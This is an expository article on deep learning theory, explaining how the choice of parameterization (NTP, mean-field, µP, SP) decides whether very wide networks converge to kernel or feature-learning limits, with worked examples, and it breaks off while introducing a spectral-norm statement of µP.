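# How Parameterization Decides What Wider Neural Networks Converge To, and What This Means for Claims That Larger Models Approach an Optimum

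## What does it mean to make a neural network infinitely wide?

An artificial neural network is a function with many adjustable coefficients, called weights, and training adjusts them until the function fits a set of examples. The function is made of layers of simple units called neurons, and a layer's width is the number of neurons in it. Since the 1990s theorists have studied what happens to these networks as the width grows without bound. The result is fairly simple for untrained networks, but for trained ones it depends on how the starting weights and the size of the training steps change as the network gets wider. Under some scaling rules the inner layers of a very wide network hardly change during training, while under others they keep adapting to the data at any width.

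The smallest network that shows the effect has a single layer of neurons between input and output, a "hidden" layer. It takes an input x, which is a list of numbers such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns one number:

f(x) = v₁φ(u₁·x) + v₂φ(u₂·x) + … + vₙφ(uₙ·x)

Here n is the width. Neuron i computes a weighted sum of the input's entries, hᵢ = uᵢ·x, called its preactivation. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to get its activation, φ(hᵢ). A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The n activations together are the network's features for x, its internal description of that input. The output weights vᵢ combine them into f(x), the logit. A classifier finally converts its logits into probabilities. Deep networks have several hidden layers, and each layer's activations are the input to the next.

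Training starts from a random initialization: the computer draws every weight independently, usually from a normal distribution with mean zero. A loss function then measures how far the outputs lie from the desired ones, for instance by averaging the squared differences over the training examples. One gradient descent step works out how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight and moves every weight a little way downhill:

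new weight = old weight − η × (derivative of the loss with respect to that weight)

The number η is the learning rate. If it is too large, the weights and outputs become enormous, and if it is too small, training barely changes them. Like the width and the spread of the initial weights, it is a hyperparameter, a setting a person picks before training begins.

### Why sums over many neurons need scaling

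The output f(x) is a sum of n terms. If the terms are independent and average to zero, they mostly cancel. By the central limit theorem, the sum then has a typical size proportional to √n, and its distribution approaches a bell curve. If the terms share a tendency that makes their average nonzero, the sum grows like n, by the law of large numbers. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), a paper on tuning large networks using small ones, bases its informal derivations on this distinction.

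If each term has size one, in the first case each is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and in the second each is +1.

| | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip terms, typical size of the sum | 10 | 100 |
| The same, divided by √n | 1 | 1 |
| The same, divided by n | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Terms of one sign, size of the sum | 100 | 10,000 |
| The same, divided by √n | 10 | 100 |
| The same, divided by n | 1 | 1 |

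Dividing by √n keeps the sum of n terms with independent random signs at a stable size as the network widens. If the terms share a sign, the divisor must be n. With the wrong divisor, the sum either shrinks to zero or grows without bound.

Both kinds of sum occur in the same network. At initialization, the output weights have random signs unrelated to the activations, so the products vᵢφ(hᵢ) mostly cancel when added. One gradient step changes this. The derivative of f(x) with respect to vᵢ is the activation φ(hᵢ), so a step on input x adds cφ(hᵢ) to each vᵢ, where c is the same for every neuron. The weights are now correlated with the activations they multiply. Their updates contribute c times the sum of the φ(hᵢ)² to the change in f(x), and squares do not cancel. In the unscaled formula above, a learning rate that works for 100 neurons can therefore change the output of a 10,000-neuron network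 far too much in a single step.

### A limit belongs to a sequence of networks

Anyone who widens a network therefore has to decide whether and how to adjust the fixed multiplier in front of each set of weights, the spread of the initial weights, and the learning rate. These interact because the multiplier scales both a weight's contribution to the output and its gradient. A rule for changing all three with width is called a parameterization. Under the formal definition in *Tensor Programs V*, a parameterization need not fix the settings at any particular width. For example, it may require that the variance of the initial weights halve when the number of inputs to a layer doubles, without specifying the starting variance.

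A single network has no infinite-width limit, because a limit belongs to a sequence and any given network is a member of many sequences. For example, the number sequences n/64 and 64/n both equal 1 at n = 64, but as n grows, the first goes to infinity and the second goes to zero. The value at n = 64 is not enough to find the limit without the rule that produces the next term.

In *Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (2024), Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan of Harvard's Kempner Institute trained convolutional networks, which are designed for images, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Width here means the number of channels, the counterpart of neurons in a layer. They started with a network of width 64 and widened it under two rules, the neural tangent parameterization (NTP) and the maximal update parameterization (µP), keeping the other hyperparameters fixed.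 They chose the constants so that at width 64 both rules gave the same network and the same course of training. As the networks grew wider, the loss on unseen test images rose under NTP and fell under µP.

The experiment shows that the effect of widening this network depends on its parameterization. Someone who had seen only the NTP runs might have concluded that wide networks are bad at this task. The networks trained for only a few passes through the data, so the experiment doesn't show how far apart the two sequences would end up after long training.

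In the one-hidden-layer network with n neurons, the neural tangent scaling (NTP) divides the output by √n, while the mean-field scaling (the form µP takes with one hidden layer) divides it by n and rescales the learning rate to match (Huang and Deng, 2026, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*). Going from 64 neurons to 256, NTP halves the output multiplier and leaves the learning rate unchanged, while the mean-field scaling cuts the multiplier to a quarter and makes the learning rate four times as large. The next section explains why this small difference makes the networks converge to different limits.

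A full description of the limit must also say what stays fixed as n grows. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, fix the number of training steps and the input dimension, and most work on the subject does something similar. *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026) calls networks "super-wide" when their width goes to infinity while the input dimension, batch size (the number of examples per step) and number of steps stay fixed. It warns that this limit overestimates performance when the amount of data is large compared with the model.

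### What the limit is good for

Theorists study infinitely wide networks because the limit makes training mathematically tractable, although nobody trains such a network directly by storing its weights. With enough neurons, the random differences between individual weights average out, so theorists can follow the population of neurons as a whole without tracking each one. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) compares this to the ideal gas law, which comes from a limit of infinitely many particles but still describes real gases of finite volume.

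The earliest success concerned untrained networks. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a one-hidden-layer network with random weights, scaled by 1/√n, converges to a Gaussian process as n goes to infinity. A Gaussian process is a random function whose outputs at any finite set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. For a fixed set of inputs, each neuron contributes an independent random term to the outputs, and all the terms have the same distribution. As with the coin-flip sum, the central limit theorem then implies that their scaled sum approaches a normal distribution. Lee and colleagues in 2017 and Matthews and colleagues in 2018 extended the result to deep networks, and *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) counts the correspondence among the first results on infinite width.

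A Gaussian process with mean zero is determined by its covariance function K(x, x′), which measures how strongly the outputs at x and x′ tend to vary together. For a network with one hidden layer, leaving out constants, K is the average of φ(u·x)φ(u·x′) over random input weights u. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) gives a closed formula for this average when φ is the ReLU. If inputs are scaled so that the preactivations have variance one, K is 0.5 for two inputs pointing in the same direction, about 0.16 for two at right angles, and 0 for two pointing in opposite directions. K therefore measures the similarity of two inputs, and the architecture and initial variances determine it before training.

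A function of this kind is a kernel. More precisely, a kernel assigns a similarity score to every pair of inputs, in such a way that the scores could serve as the covariances of some random function. Kernel regression uses the scores to make predictions. Given training inputs x₁, …, xₘ with target values y₁, …, yₘ, it predicts

f(x) = c₁K(x, x₁) + c₂K(x, x₂) + … + cₘK(x, xₘ)

and picks the coefficients cⱼ so that f reproduces the targets on the training inputs, or comes close to them if the targets are noisy. A new input thus gets an answer that leans on the training examples it resembles. Suppose there is one training example, with target 10, and the kernel is the ReLU one above. A new input in the same direction gets the prediction 10, one at right angles gets about 3.2, and one in the opposite direction gets 0.

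Theorists like this method because finding the coefficients only requires solving a system of linear equations, so they can calculate what it will predict, and often how accurately, without running any experiments. The drawback is that the kernel never changes. If two photographs of the same dog start with a low similarity score, no amount of training data will raise it. A network that learns features can raise it, because its activations on the two photographs can move closer together during training.

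Updating the Gaussian process on training data by Bayes' rule already gives a form of kernel regression. But the Gaussian-process result does not describe what gradient descent does to a wide network, and it cannot by itself distinguish one parameterization from another. Software usually defaults to the standard parameterization (SP), which sets the initial variance proportional to one over a layer's number of inputs and uses one learning rate for all layers. Bahri and colleagues point out that SP and NTP lead to the same Gaussian process at infinite width, even though they can behave differently under gradient descent. Dividing the output by n makes the initial output shrink to zero, but this does not determine what training will do either. Under NTP with a small enough learning rate, gradient descent on the squared loss is also kernel regression, with a different kernel, but this is not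 true under µP.

### Two questions

The first questions are which limit a network approaches as it gets wider and whether networks of the sizes people train are close to it.

Simon and colleagues use the name "Discretization Hypothesis" for the idea that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to models of infinite size. They think many theorists believe this, though nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. They also review evidence that the internal representations of different networks grow more alike as the models get larger and perform better. Some researchers take this as a sign of convergence on a single universal representation, although the apparent convergence depends a good deal on how one measures similarity. These ideas can lead to the further claim that ever larger models approach some optimum, whether that means the lowest training loss, the lowest expected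 loss on new data or the highest expected reward. Such a claim is about a sequence of models, so it depends on the rule for getting from each model to the next. The second question is whether the claim can be assessed at all before someone has specified that rule and worked out where it leads.

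## Why do two scaling rules send the same network to different limits?

NTP and the mean-field rule differ in only two numbers, so a single calculation covers both. Write the one-hidden-layer network with an explicit multiplier m in front of the sum,

f(x) = m × [v₁φ(u₁·x) + v₂φ(u₂·x) + … + vₙφ(uₙ·x)]

and draw every weight from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one. NTP sets m = 1/√n and keeps the learning rate at a constant η. The mean-field rule sets m = 1/n and raises the learning rate to ηn.

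### One gradient step

Suppose there is one training example, an input x with target y, and the loss is half the squared error, (y − f(x))²/2. Let r = y − f(x) be the error that remains. The derivative of f(x) with respect to vᵢ is mφ(hᵢ). With respect to uᵢ it is m vᵢφ′(hᵢ)x, where φ′ is the slope of φ. One gradient step then makes these changes:

change in vᵢ = s φ(hᵢ)

change in uᵢ = s vᵢφ′(hᵢ) x

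where s = (learning rate) × m × r. The other factors have an ordinary size at any width, so s alone decides how far a neuron moves. Under NTP, s = ηr/√n, and each preactivation moves by about one over √n. Under the mean-field rule the n in the learning rate cancels the 1/n in the multiplier, so s = ηr, and each preactivation moves by an amount that does not depend on width. Yang and Hu find the same two sizes at every later step, as long as the number of steps does not grow with n.

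The output behaves differently. Adding up the effects of all these small weight changes gives, to first order,

change in f(x) ≈ m × s × (sum over neurons of φ(hᵢ)² + vᵢ²φ′(hᵢ)²|x|²)

The factor m × s is the learning rate times m² times r, which equals ηr/n under both rules. The change in the output is therefore ηr times an average over neurons, which approaches a constant as n grows.

How much the neurons change depends on the learning rate times m, and how much the output changes depends on the learning rate times m². Going from NTP to the mean-field rule divides m by √n and multiplies the learning rate by n. This makes the first product √n times larger and leaves the second unchanged.

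The simplest case has a linear activation φ(h) = h, input 1, target 1, η = 0.25, and an initial output of 0. Under the mean-field rule, the initial output tends to 0 as width grows. Under NTP it is random and of order one, but giving each neuron a twin with the same input weight and the opposite output weight makes it 0. We also set the averages of uᵢ² and vᵢ² to exactly one, their value in the limit. The first step is then as follows.

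| | NTP, n = 100 | NTP, n = 10,000 | Mean-field, n = 100 | Mean-field, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output multiplier | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate | 0.25 | 0.25 | 25 | 2,500 |
| Movement of a neuron with output weight 1 | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Output after the step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The learning rate of 2,500 is so large only because of how the network's weights are written. Yang and Hu write the same network with a constant learning rate by shrinking the variance of all the stored weights to 1/n, then multiplying the input weights by √n and the output weights by 1/√n. The function and its whole course of training stay the same. This rewritten form is µP for one hidden layer.

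### How the output changes when no neuron does

In the NTP network with 10,000 neurons, the preactivations have a typical size of 1 and change by about 0.0025, yet the output moves halfway to its target.

These small changes add up because they are coordinated. Each preactivation changes in proportion to its neuron's output weight. Here the output is too low, so preactivations with positive output weights rise and those with negative output weights fall. Both changes raise the output because the network multiplies each one by the same output weight again, giving a factor of vᵢ², which is never negative. The output weights also change in proportion to the activations they multiply. In the example, each neuron's contribution to the output rises by an average of only 0.00005, but 10,000 neurons together raise the output by 0.5. If the changes had random signs, they would typically shift the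 output by less than 0.01.

The hidden layers also learn under NTP. In this example, the hidden weights account for half of the change in the output. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) likewise note in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that each hidden activation in a deep network changes less as the layers widen, but the collective change is large enough for the lower layers to contribute to learning. In the limit, the features do not visibly change, because the activations for a given input end up almost exactly where they started.

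### The neural tangent kernel

So far the calculation has tracked only the output on the training input. To find what happens to the output on some other input x′, one needs to know how far the two outputs depend on the same weights. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures this:

Θ(x, x′) = sum over all weights θ of (∂f(x)/∂θ) × (∂f(x′)/∂θ)

If raising a certain weight raises both outputs, that weight adds a positive term. If it raises one and lowers the other, the term is negative. For the one-hidden-layer network under NTP, the sum becomes an average over neurons:

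Θ(x, x′) = average of [φ(hᵢ)φ(hᵢ′) + vᵢ²φ′(hᵢ)φ′(hᵢ′)(x·x′)]

where hᵢ and hᵢ′ are neuron i's preactivations on the two inputs. Under the mean-field rule the raw sum is n times smaller and the learning rate n times larger. Moving that factor of n from the learning rate into the kernel gives the same formula for both rules. A gradient step on the example (x, y) then changes the output at x′ as follows:

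new f(x′) ≈ old f(x′) + η Θ(x′, x) r

The first term inside the average gives the Gaussian-process kernel K at initialization. The second term comes from training the hidden weights. In the earlier ReLU example, the second term raises the kernel from 0.5 to 1 for two inputs in the same direction and adds nothing for two at right angles. With zero initial output, the prediction at right angles therefore falls from about 3.2 to about 1.6.

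The kernel update has the same form under both rules, but in the infinite-width limit Θ changes during training only under the mean-field rule. At initialization, Θ is an average over n independent neurons, so by the law of large numbers it approaches a function that does not depend on the random draw. A training step under NTP moves each neuron by about 1/√n, so the average cannot change by much more than that, and the change vanishes as n grows. Under the mean-field rule, a step moves each neuron by an amount that does not shrink with n, in a direction correlated with its own weights, so the changes do not average out.

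Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel is fixed at the start and stays fixed during training, for fully connected networks of any depth under NTP. Their proof of constancy requires a smooth nonlinearity and a total training signal that stays bounded as the network widens. They show that the signal stays bounded for squared loss. With Θ fixed, each training step is a step of kernel regression. The error along each eigenvector of the matrix of kernel values on the training inputs shrinks at a constant rate, which is faster for larger eigenvalues. We can therefore solve the training of an infinitely wide NTP network exactly, even though the loss is a complicated function of the weights.

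The kernel limit is also called the "lazy regime" and the feature-learning limit the "rich regime". *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) defines the two by whether the NTK stays constant during training. This usually coincides with whether the neurons move, but Yang and Hu point out an exception. If the activation is linear and only the hidden weights train, the kernel depends only on the average of vᵢ², which stays constant, even though under the mean-field rule the neurons move by an amount that doesn't shrink with width.

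### The second step

In the worked example both rules give an output of 0.5 after one step, so the first step cannot tell them apart from the outside. The second can. For a linear activation and input 1, the kernel is a single number λ, the average of uᵢ² + vᵢ², which starts at 2. One can also write down the updates exactly, with no first-order approximation:

new f = f + ηλr + c × η²r²f

new λ = λ + c × (η²r²λ + 4ηrf)

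where c = 1/n under NTP and c = 1 under the mean-field rule. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, derived the NTP version for a target of zero. Extending it to other targets and to the mean-field rule takes only a few lines of algebra.

As n goes to infinity, the terms with c vanish under NTP, so the kernel stays at 2 and each step removes half of the remaining error. Under the mean-field rule, these terms remain at every width.

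| Steps taken | Kernel limit, output | Kernel limit, λ | Mean-field limit, output | Mean-field limit, λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.125 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.773 | 2.408 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 2 | 0.912 | 2.591 |

The mean-field output after two steps is its starting value of 0.5 plus a kernel term and a term in η². The kernel term adds 0.25 × 2.125 × 0.5, or about 0.266, where the original kernel would have added 0.25. The η² term adds the last 0.008. Yang and Hu explain that this term appears because both layers change in the same step, so the change in one multiplies the change in the other.

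Two example neurons show why the kernel grows. On the first step, each weight of a neuron gains 0.25 times the other, so a neuron with weights (1, 1) moves to (1.25, 1.25) and one with weights (1, −1) moves to (0.75, −0.75). The neurons start as a round cloud in the plane of input and output weights. Training stretches this cloud along the direction in which a neuron helps to raise the output and squeezes it along the perpendicular direction. Stretching adds more to the average squared weight than squeezing removes, since 1.25² + 0.75² is 2.125, up from 1² + 1² = 2. The same distortion happens under NTP, but it is √n times weaker for each neuron.

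In this example, a finite NTP network is already close to its limit. With 100 neurons the second output is 0.7502, and with 10,000 it agrees with 0.75 to five decimal places. The mean-field equations here do not contain n, because the activation is linear and there is only one input. Networks of 100 and 10,000 neurons with the same initial averages therefore give identical outputs. In general, a finite mean-field network only approaches its limit.

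The two limits differ even when the learning rate is infinitely small. The quadratic term disappears as the learning rate goes to zero, but the kernel λ still grows under the mean-field rule. That rule then keeps λ² − 4f² constant, so λ rises from 2 to √8, about 2.83, by the time the output f reaches its target.

Both networks end up with the same function here, f(x) = x, because a linear function of one number leaves nothing else to learn. The example shows that the two networks train differently, but finding out whether the limits also learn different things would require richer data.

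### When the kernel stays fixed

Under NTP, the small changes at each step do not add up to a large change over a long training run, provided the loss is squared and the learning rate is small enough. Bahri and colleagues show this for gradient descent when the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel matrix, λ_min, is positive and the learning rate η is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. The kernel then stays within about 1/√n of its initial value throughout training. The network's outputs also stay within about 1/√n of those of a linearized model, which replaces the network with its first-order approximation around the initial weights. The changes stay small because the error shrinks exponentially, and the gradients shrink with it.

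A larger learning rate can break this. In the linear example, the threshold is η = 1. With η = 1.5, each step under NTP multiplies the error by 1 − 1.5 × 2 = −2, so the error flips sign and doubles. At infinite width, the kernel still does not change over a fixed number of steps, and the loss grows. In a finite network, the error reaches about √n after a number of steps proportional to log n, or about seven steps for 10,000 neurons. At that point, the terms with a factor of 1/n are no longer small.

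Lewkowycz and colleagues show that these terms then shrink the kernel until the learning rate is stable again and training converges, which they call the catapult effect. In their model, this happens for learning rates between 2/λ and 4/λ, with λ taken at initialization, and training diverges above 4/λ. So even under NTP, the kernel can move in a limit where the number of steps grows with log n. This doesn't contradict Yang and Hu's results, which keep the number of steps fixed.

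### Where the two limits came from

Both limits date from 2018, and the mean-field limit came slightly earlier, in April. In *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2018), Mei, Montanari and Nguyen studied a network whose output is the average of its n neurons' contributions. Their update for each neuron omits the factor of 1/n, which amounts to multiplying the learning rate by n. They compared the neurons to particles in a gas, where a particle's position is the list of that neuron's weights. The other neurons affect each neuron only through the average output, so in the limit of many neurons, the density of the particles obeys a partial differential equation.

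Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, in *Mean Field Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018), proved a similar convergence and described it as a law of large numbers for neural networks. They also showed that the trained neurons become independent of one another in the limit. *Trainability and Accuracy of Neural Networks* (2018) also used an interacting-particle approach.

The expected squared loss is a convex function of the density, so it has no bad local minima. Mei and colleagues warn that this does not generally guarantee that gradient descent on a very wide network will find the best possible solution. Gradient descent can only move particles continuously from where they are, so it cannot make every small change to the density that convexity would allow. They do prove convergence for a version with added noise and regularization, but that version's objective includes a penalty on very uneven densities,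 so it does not minimize exactly the expected loss.

Wide networks behave like kernel methods only under some scaling rules. After Jacot and colleagues posted the NTK paper in June 2018, the kernel limit made it possible to prove that gradient descent reaches zero training loss despite the complicated loss surface. For a while it therefore looked like a general theory of very wide networks, and width alone seemed to explain why they behaved like kernel methods.

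### Output scale, not width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), argued that this explanation credits the wrong cause. They called training lazy when a model stays close to its linearization throughout, and they asked when this happens for any differentiable model, neural network or not. Their answer compares two speeds. Training is lazy if the loss falls a long way before the model's gradient changes appreciably. For squared loss this holds when the following ratio is small:

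κ = (initial distance from the target) × (size of second derivatives) / (size of first derivatives)²

Multiplying the model's output by a number α multiplies its second derivatives by α and its squared first derivatives by α². If the initial output is zero, the initial distance from the target does not change, so κ shrinks like 1/α. A large enough α therefore makes almost any smooth model lazy, at any size. Intuitively, the output becomes so sensitive to the weights that they barely have to move to fit the data.

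For a one-hidden-layer network with n hidden units, random weights and output multiplier m, Chizat and colleagues bound the expected κ by a constant times (1/√n + 1/(nm)). Under NTP, m is 1/√n, so both terms go to zero as n grows. The mean-field rule sets m to 1/n, which keeps the second term at 1 however wide the network is.

The two rules are related by such a rescaling. Multiplying a mean-field network's output by √n and dividing its learning rate by n, where n is its width, gives the NTP network of the same width. Widening a network under NTP therefore both adds neurons and increases the output scale, and the larger scale freezes the features. In the worked example, we can keep the mean-field network at 100 neurons, multiply its output by 1,000 and divide its learning rate by a million. A neuron with output weight 1 then moves by 0.00025 on the first step, a tenth as far as in the NTP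 network with 10,000 neurons, and the output still reaches 0.5.

Width still matters, because the averages settle down only in wide networks. How the output scale m changes as the width n grows also matters, because there are rules between NTP and the mean-field rule. If m = n⁻ᵃ and the learning rate is ηn²ᵃ⁻¹, the output again changes by a constant amount per step, and each neuron moves by about nᵃ⁻¹. NTP is the case a = 1/2, and the mean-field rule is the case a = 1.

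*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) derives the same kind of one-parameter family for a three-layer linear network and calls the parameter "richness". Behavior changes smoothly along this scale at finite width but jumps at infinite width, where every rule short of the mean-field end gives a kernel limit. Networks can approach that limit very slowly as width grows. With a = 0.9, neurons move about 63% as far as under the mean-field rule at n = 100, and still about 40% as far at n = 10,000. A network scaled this way would visibly learn features at both widths, even though its infinite-width limit learns none.

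## Which limits can a deep network approach?

With one hidden layer, a single exponent was enough to separate NTP from the mean-field rule. A deeper network has three kinds of weights. Input weights connect a fixed number of inputs to n neurons, hidden weights connect n neurons to n neurons, and output weights connect n neurons to the logit. A rule may scale each kind differently with width, so there could be many different limits. Yang and Hu analyzed every rule that uses powers of n and found that each leads to one of the two kinds of limit already described, unless it makes the network blow up or never train.

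### Scaling rules as exponents

Yang and Hu call such a rule an abc-parametrization, after its three sets of exponents:

- a sets the multiplier. The network computes with n⁻ᵃ times the stored weights, and training adjusts the stored weights.
- b sets the initial size. The stored weights start with standard deviation n⁻ᵇ.
- c sets the learning rate, ηn⁻ᶜ, where η does not depend on width.

Each layer has its own a and b, and all layers share c. In the table, the three entries in a cell are for the input, hidden and output weights.

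| | SP | NTP | Mean-field (one hidden layer) | µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0, 0, 0 | 0, ½, ½ | 0, none, 1 | −½, 0, ½ |
| b | 0, ½, ½ | 0, 0, 0 | 0, none, 0 | ½, ½, ½ |
| c | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Rules that look different here can produce identical training. If we add any number θ to every a, subtract θ from every b and subtract 2θ from every c, the network computes the same function at every step of training. A weight's initial size after the multiplier is applied depends only on a + b. The multiplier affects each weight update twice, once in the gradient and once when the network uses the updated weight, so the effective learning rate depends only on 2a + c. Setting θ = −½ turns the mean-field column into the µP column without its hidden layers.

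These two sums make the rules easier to compare. An entry of ½ means the quantity shrinks like 1/√n, and an entry of −1 means it grows like n.

| | SP | SP with learning rate η/n | NTP | µP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial size, a + b | 0, ½, ½ | 0, ½, ½ | 0, ½, ½ | 0, ½, 1 |
| Effective learning rate, 2a + c | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 | −1, 0, 1 |

Compared with NTP, µP starts the output weights √n times smaller and trains the input and hidden weights with an effective learning rate n times larger. The output weights have the same effective learning rate under both.

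### How fast feature change vanishes

A parameterization is stable if, as the width n grows, the activations at initialization neither vanish nor blow up, and the activations and logits stay bounded over any fixed number of training steps. It is trivial if the logits do not change during training in the infinite-width limit. Roughly, the learning rate is too large in an unstable parameterization and too small in a trivial one.

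Among the stable rules, one further number decides the kind of limit. Yang and Hu call it r, and it has nothing to do with the error r of the previous section. During training, the activations in the last hidden layer change by about n⁻ʳ. Three things determine how much a layer contributes to this change:

1. The gradient that reaches the layer is about as large as the output weights. These have an initial part with exponent a + b and a learned part with exponent 2a + c, both taken at the output layer. The larger part dominates, so the gradient's exponent g is the smaller of the two.
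2. The layer's own effective learning rate adds its exponent, 2a + c.
3. The next forward pass multiplies the weight changes by activations that correlate with them and adds up the products. A hidden layer adds n such terms, which subtracts 1 from the exponent. The input layer adds a fixed number of terms, which subtracts nothing.

The exponent r is the smallest total over all layers before the output.

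Under NTP, the output weights have exponents ½ and 1, so g = ½. A hidden layer gives ½ + 1 − 1 = ½ and the input layer gives ½ + 0 = ½, so r = ½ and feature changes shrink like 1/√n. Under µP, both output exponents are 1, so g = 1. A hidden layer gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and the input layer gives 1 − 1 = 0, so r = 0 and feature changes do not shrink.

Stability requires r ≥ 0 and bounded changes in the logit. The change from learned output weights acting on the features stays bounded if 2a + c ≥ 1 at the output layer. The change from initial output weights acting on changed features stays bounded if a + b + r ≥ 1 at that layer. A stable rule is nontrivial when at least one of the last two inequalities holds with equality.

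### The Dynamical Dichotomy

Yang and Hu's main theorem, the Dynamical Dichotomy, is that every stable, nontrivial abc-parametrization has a limit that either learns features or follows kernel gradient descent, but not both. The limit learns features if r = 0 and follows kernel gradient descent if r is positive. Even r = 0.1 gives a kernel limit, which is why the intermediate rules of the previous section don't learn features in the limit.

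The theorem shows that no rule in the family gives a limit whose features stay fixed while its outputs follow a more complicated law, such as the kernel equation with higher-order corrections. This isn't true by definition, because Yang and Hu define the kernel regime by the outputs alone, requiring one fixed kernel that predicts every step for any training data.

A feature-learning network must also start with an output of zero in the limit. With r = 0, the second logit condition requires a + b ≥ 1 at the output layer, so each output weight starts no larger than about 1/n. Because the weights have random signs, the logit starts no larger than about 1/√n. Any stable, nontrivial rule whose initial outputs stay random, as in a Gaussian process, therefore leads to a kernel limit.

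The output in a feature-learning limit remains deterministic throughout training, so every random initialization gives the same function. People often estimate a model's uncertainty by training it from several random initializations and comparing the results. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, quoted in Microsoft Research's *On infinitely wide neural networks that exhibit feature learning*, pointed out that this method can't work in the limit.

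In a kernel limit, the current outputs, the data and the learning rate are enough to predict how the next training step changes the network's outputs. In a feature-learning limit they are not, and Yang and Hu give an example with a ReLU network. Its output is zero everywhere at initialization, and a training step changes it. But a few steps with a very large learning rate can push every neuron into the range where the ReLU returns zero. The output is then zero everywhere again, but further training steps no longer change it.

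### Why the standard parameterization blows up

SP does not appear in either kind of limit described so far because it is unstable when the learning rate does not depend on width. A network with two hidden layers and linear activations shows this. Let the input be x = 1. The first hidden layer is h = Ux, the second is k = Wh, and the output is f = V·k. SP initializes the entries of U with variance 1 and those of W and V with variance 1/n, so f and the entries of h and k all start with a typical size of 1.

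Let e = y − f be the error, and train only W, with learning rate ε. (Training all the layers leads to the same conclusion.) The derivative of f with respect to Wᵢⱼ is Vᵢhⱼ, so one step on the squared loss gives

change in Wᵢⱼ = ε e Vᵢhⱼ

change in kᵢ = ε e Vᵢ × (h₁² + … + hₙ²) ≈ ε e n Vᵢ

change in f = ε e n × (V₁² + … + Vₙ²) ≈ ε e n

With ε = 0.001, this step corrects a tenth of the error in a network with 100 neurons per layer, but with 10,000 neurons per layer it overshoots, moving the logit by ten times the error. The learning rate has to fall like 1/n to keep the logit bounded. Yang and Hu trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 using squared loss, and found that the largest usable learning rate fell like 1/n under SP and stayed constant under µP.

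With a learning rate of ε = η/n, the logit changes by ηe, which does not grow with n. But each kᵢ changes by only ηeVᵢ, and Vᵢ has a typical size of 1/√n, so the change in each feature shrinks to zero as n grows. On another input x′, the output changes by ηe times x·x′, which is a kernel gradient step with a fixed linear kernel. This matches the general formula, which gives r = ½ for SP with this learning rate.

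A learning rate of η/√n does not work as a compromise. The entries of k would change by an amount that does not depend on n, but the logit would change by about √n, because the change in each kᵢ has the same sign as Vᵢ. Under SP, the output weights are too large for the features to change this much without the logit growing without bound as n increases.

In the review *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025), the claim that SP fails is specific to squared loss. This restriction matters because many networks are classifiers trained with other losses.

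### Two changes that give µP

The first change is to divide the logit by √n and keep the learning rate constant. In the example, f becomes V·k/√n, which also divides the gradient for W by √n. The change in kᵢ is then about εe√n Vᵢ, and the change in f is about εe. Since Vᵢ scales as 1/√n, neither change depends on width.

This already gives r = 0, since r depends only on the layer that contributes most. But training the input weights still changes h by only about 1/n, which vanishes as n grows, because the gradient reaching each entry of h is a sum of n terms with random signs, each of size about n to the power −3/2. The second change, which completes µP, is to store the input weights √n times smaller and multiply them by √n when the network uses them. This leaves the initial function unchanged, makes the effective learning rate of the input weights n times larger, and lets h change by an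 ordinary amount too.

Yang and Hu prove that µP is the only stable abc-parametrization, up to the symmetry above, that is maximal in two respects. Every layer's update must affect the next layer, or the logit, by an amount that does not vanish with width. The initial output weights must also turn feature changes into a non-vanishing change in the logit. The exponents show why there is only one such rule:

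- For the output layer's update to count fully, its 2a + c must be 1.
- For its initial weights to count fully, its a + b must be 1, since r = 0.
- Both output exponents are then 1, so g = 1. This forces 2a + c to be 0 in the hidden layers and −1 in the input layer.
- Stability fixes the remaining initial sizes.

"Maximal" here describes how the size of updates scales with width. The theorem doesn't show that µP reaches a lower loss than other rules, on training data or on new data.

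NTP is the corresponding maximal rule among those with kernel limits. According to *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025), every other stable, nontrivial rule follows from µP or NTP by setting some initial weights or learning rates to zero. For example, SP with learning rate η/n has the same exponents as NTP except in the input layer, where its learning rate is much smaller, so it has the same limit as an NTP network with frozen input weights.

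Extending the mean-field rule to deep networks by giving every layer after the first a multiplier of 1/n fails when there are four or more layers of weights, as Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud (2021) showed in *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit*. The signal shrinks by a factor of √n at each hidden layer, so an infinitely wide network starts at a point where the gradient is zero. With learning rates that stay constant over time, the network's output either never changes or explodes. A very large learning rate on the first step alone gets training started. The network then behaves like a µP network whose initial hidden weights disappear after that step.

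### The same rule in terms of matrix norms

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, found a shorter way to state µP. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Their condition is that each weight matrix, and each update to it, should have a spectral norm proportional to

√(number of outputs / number of inputs)

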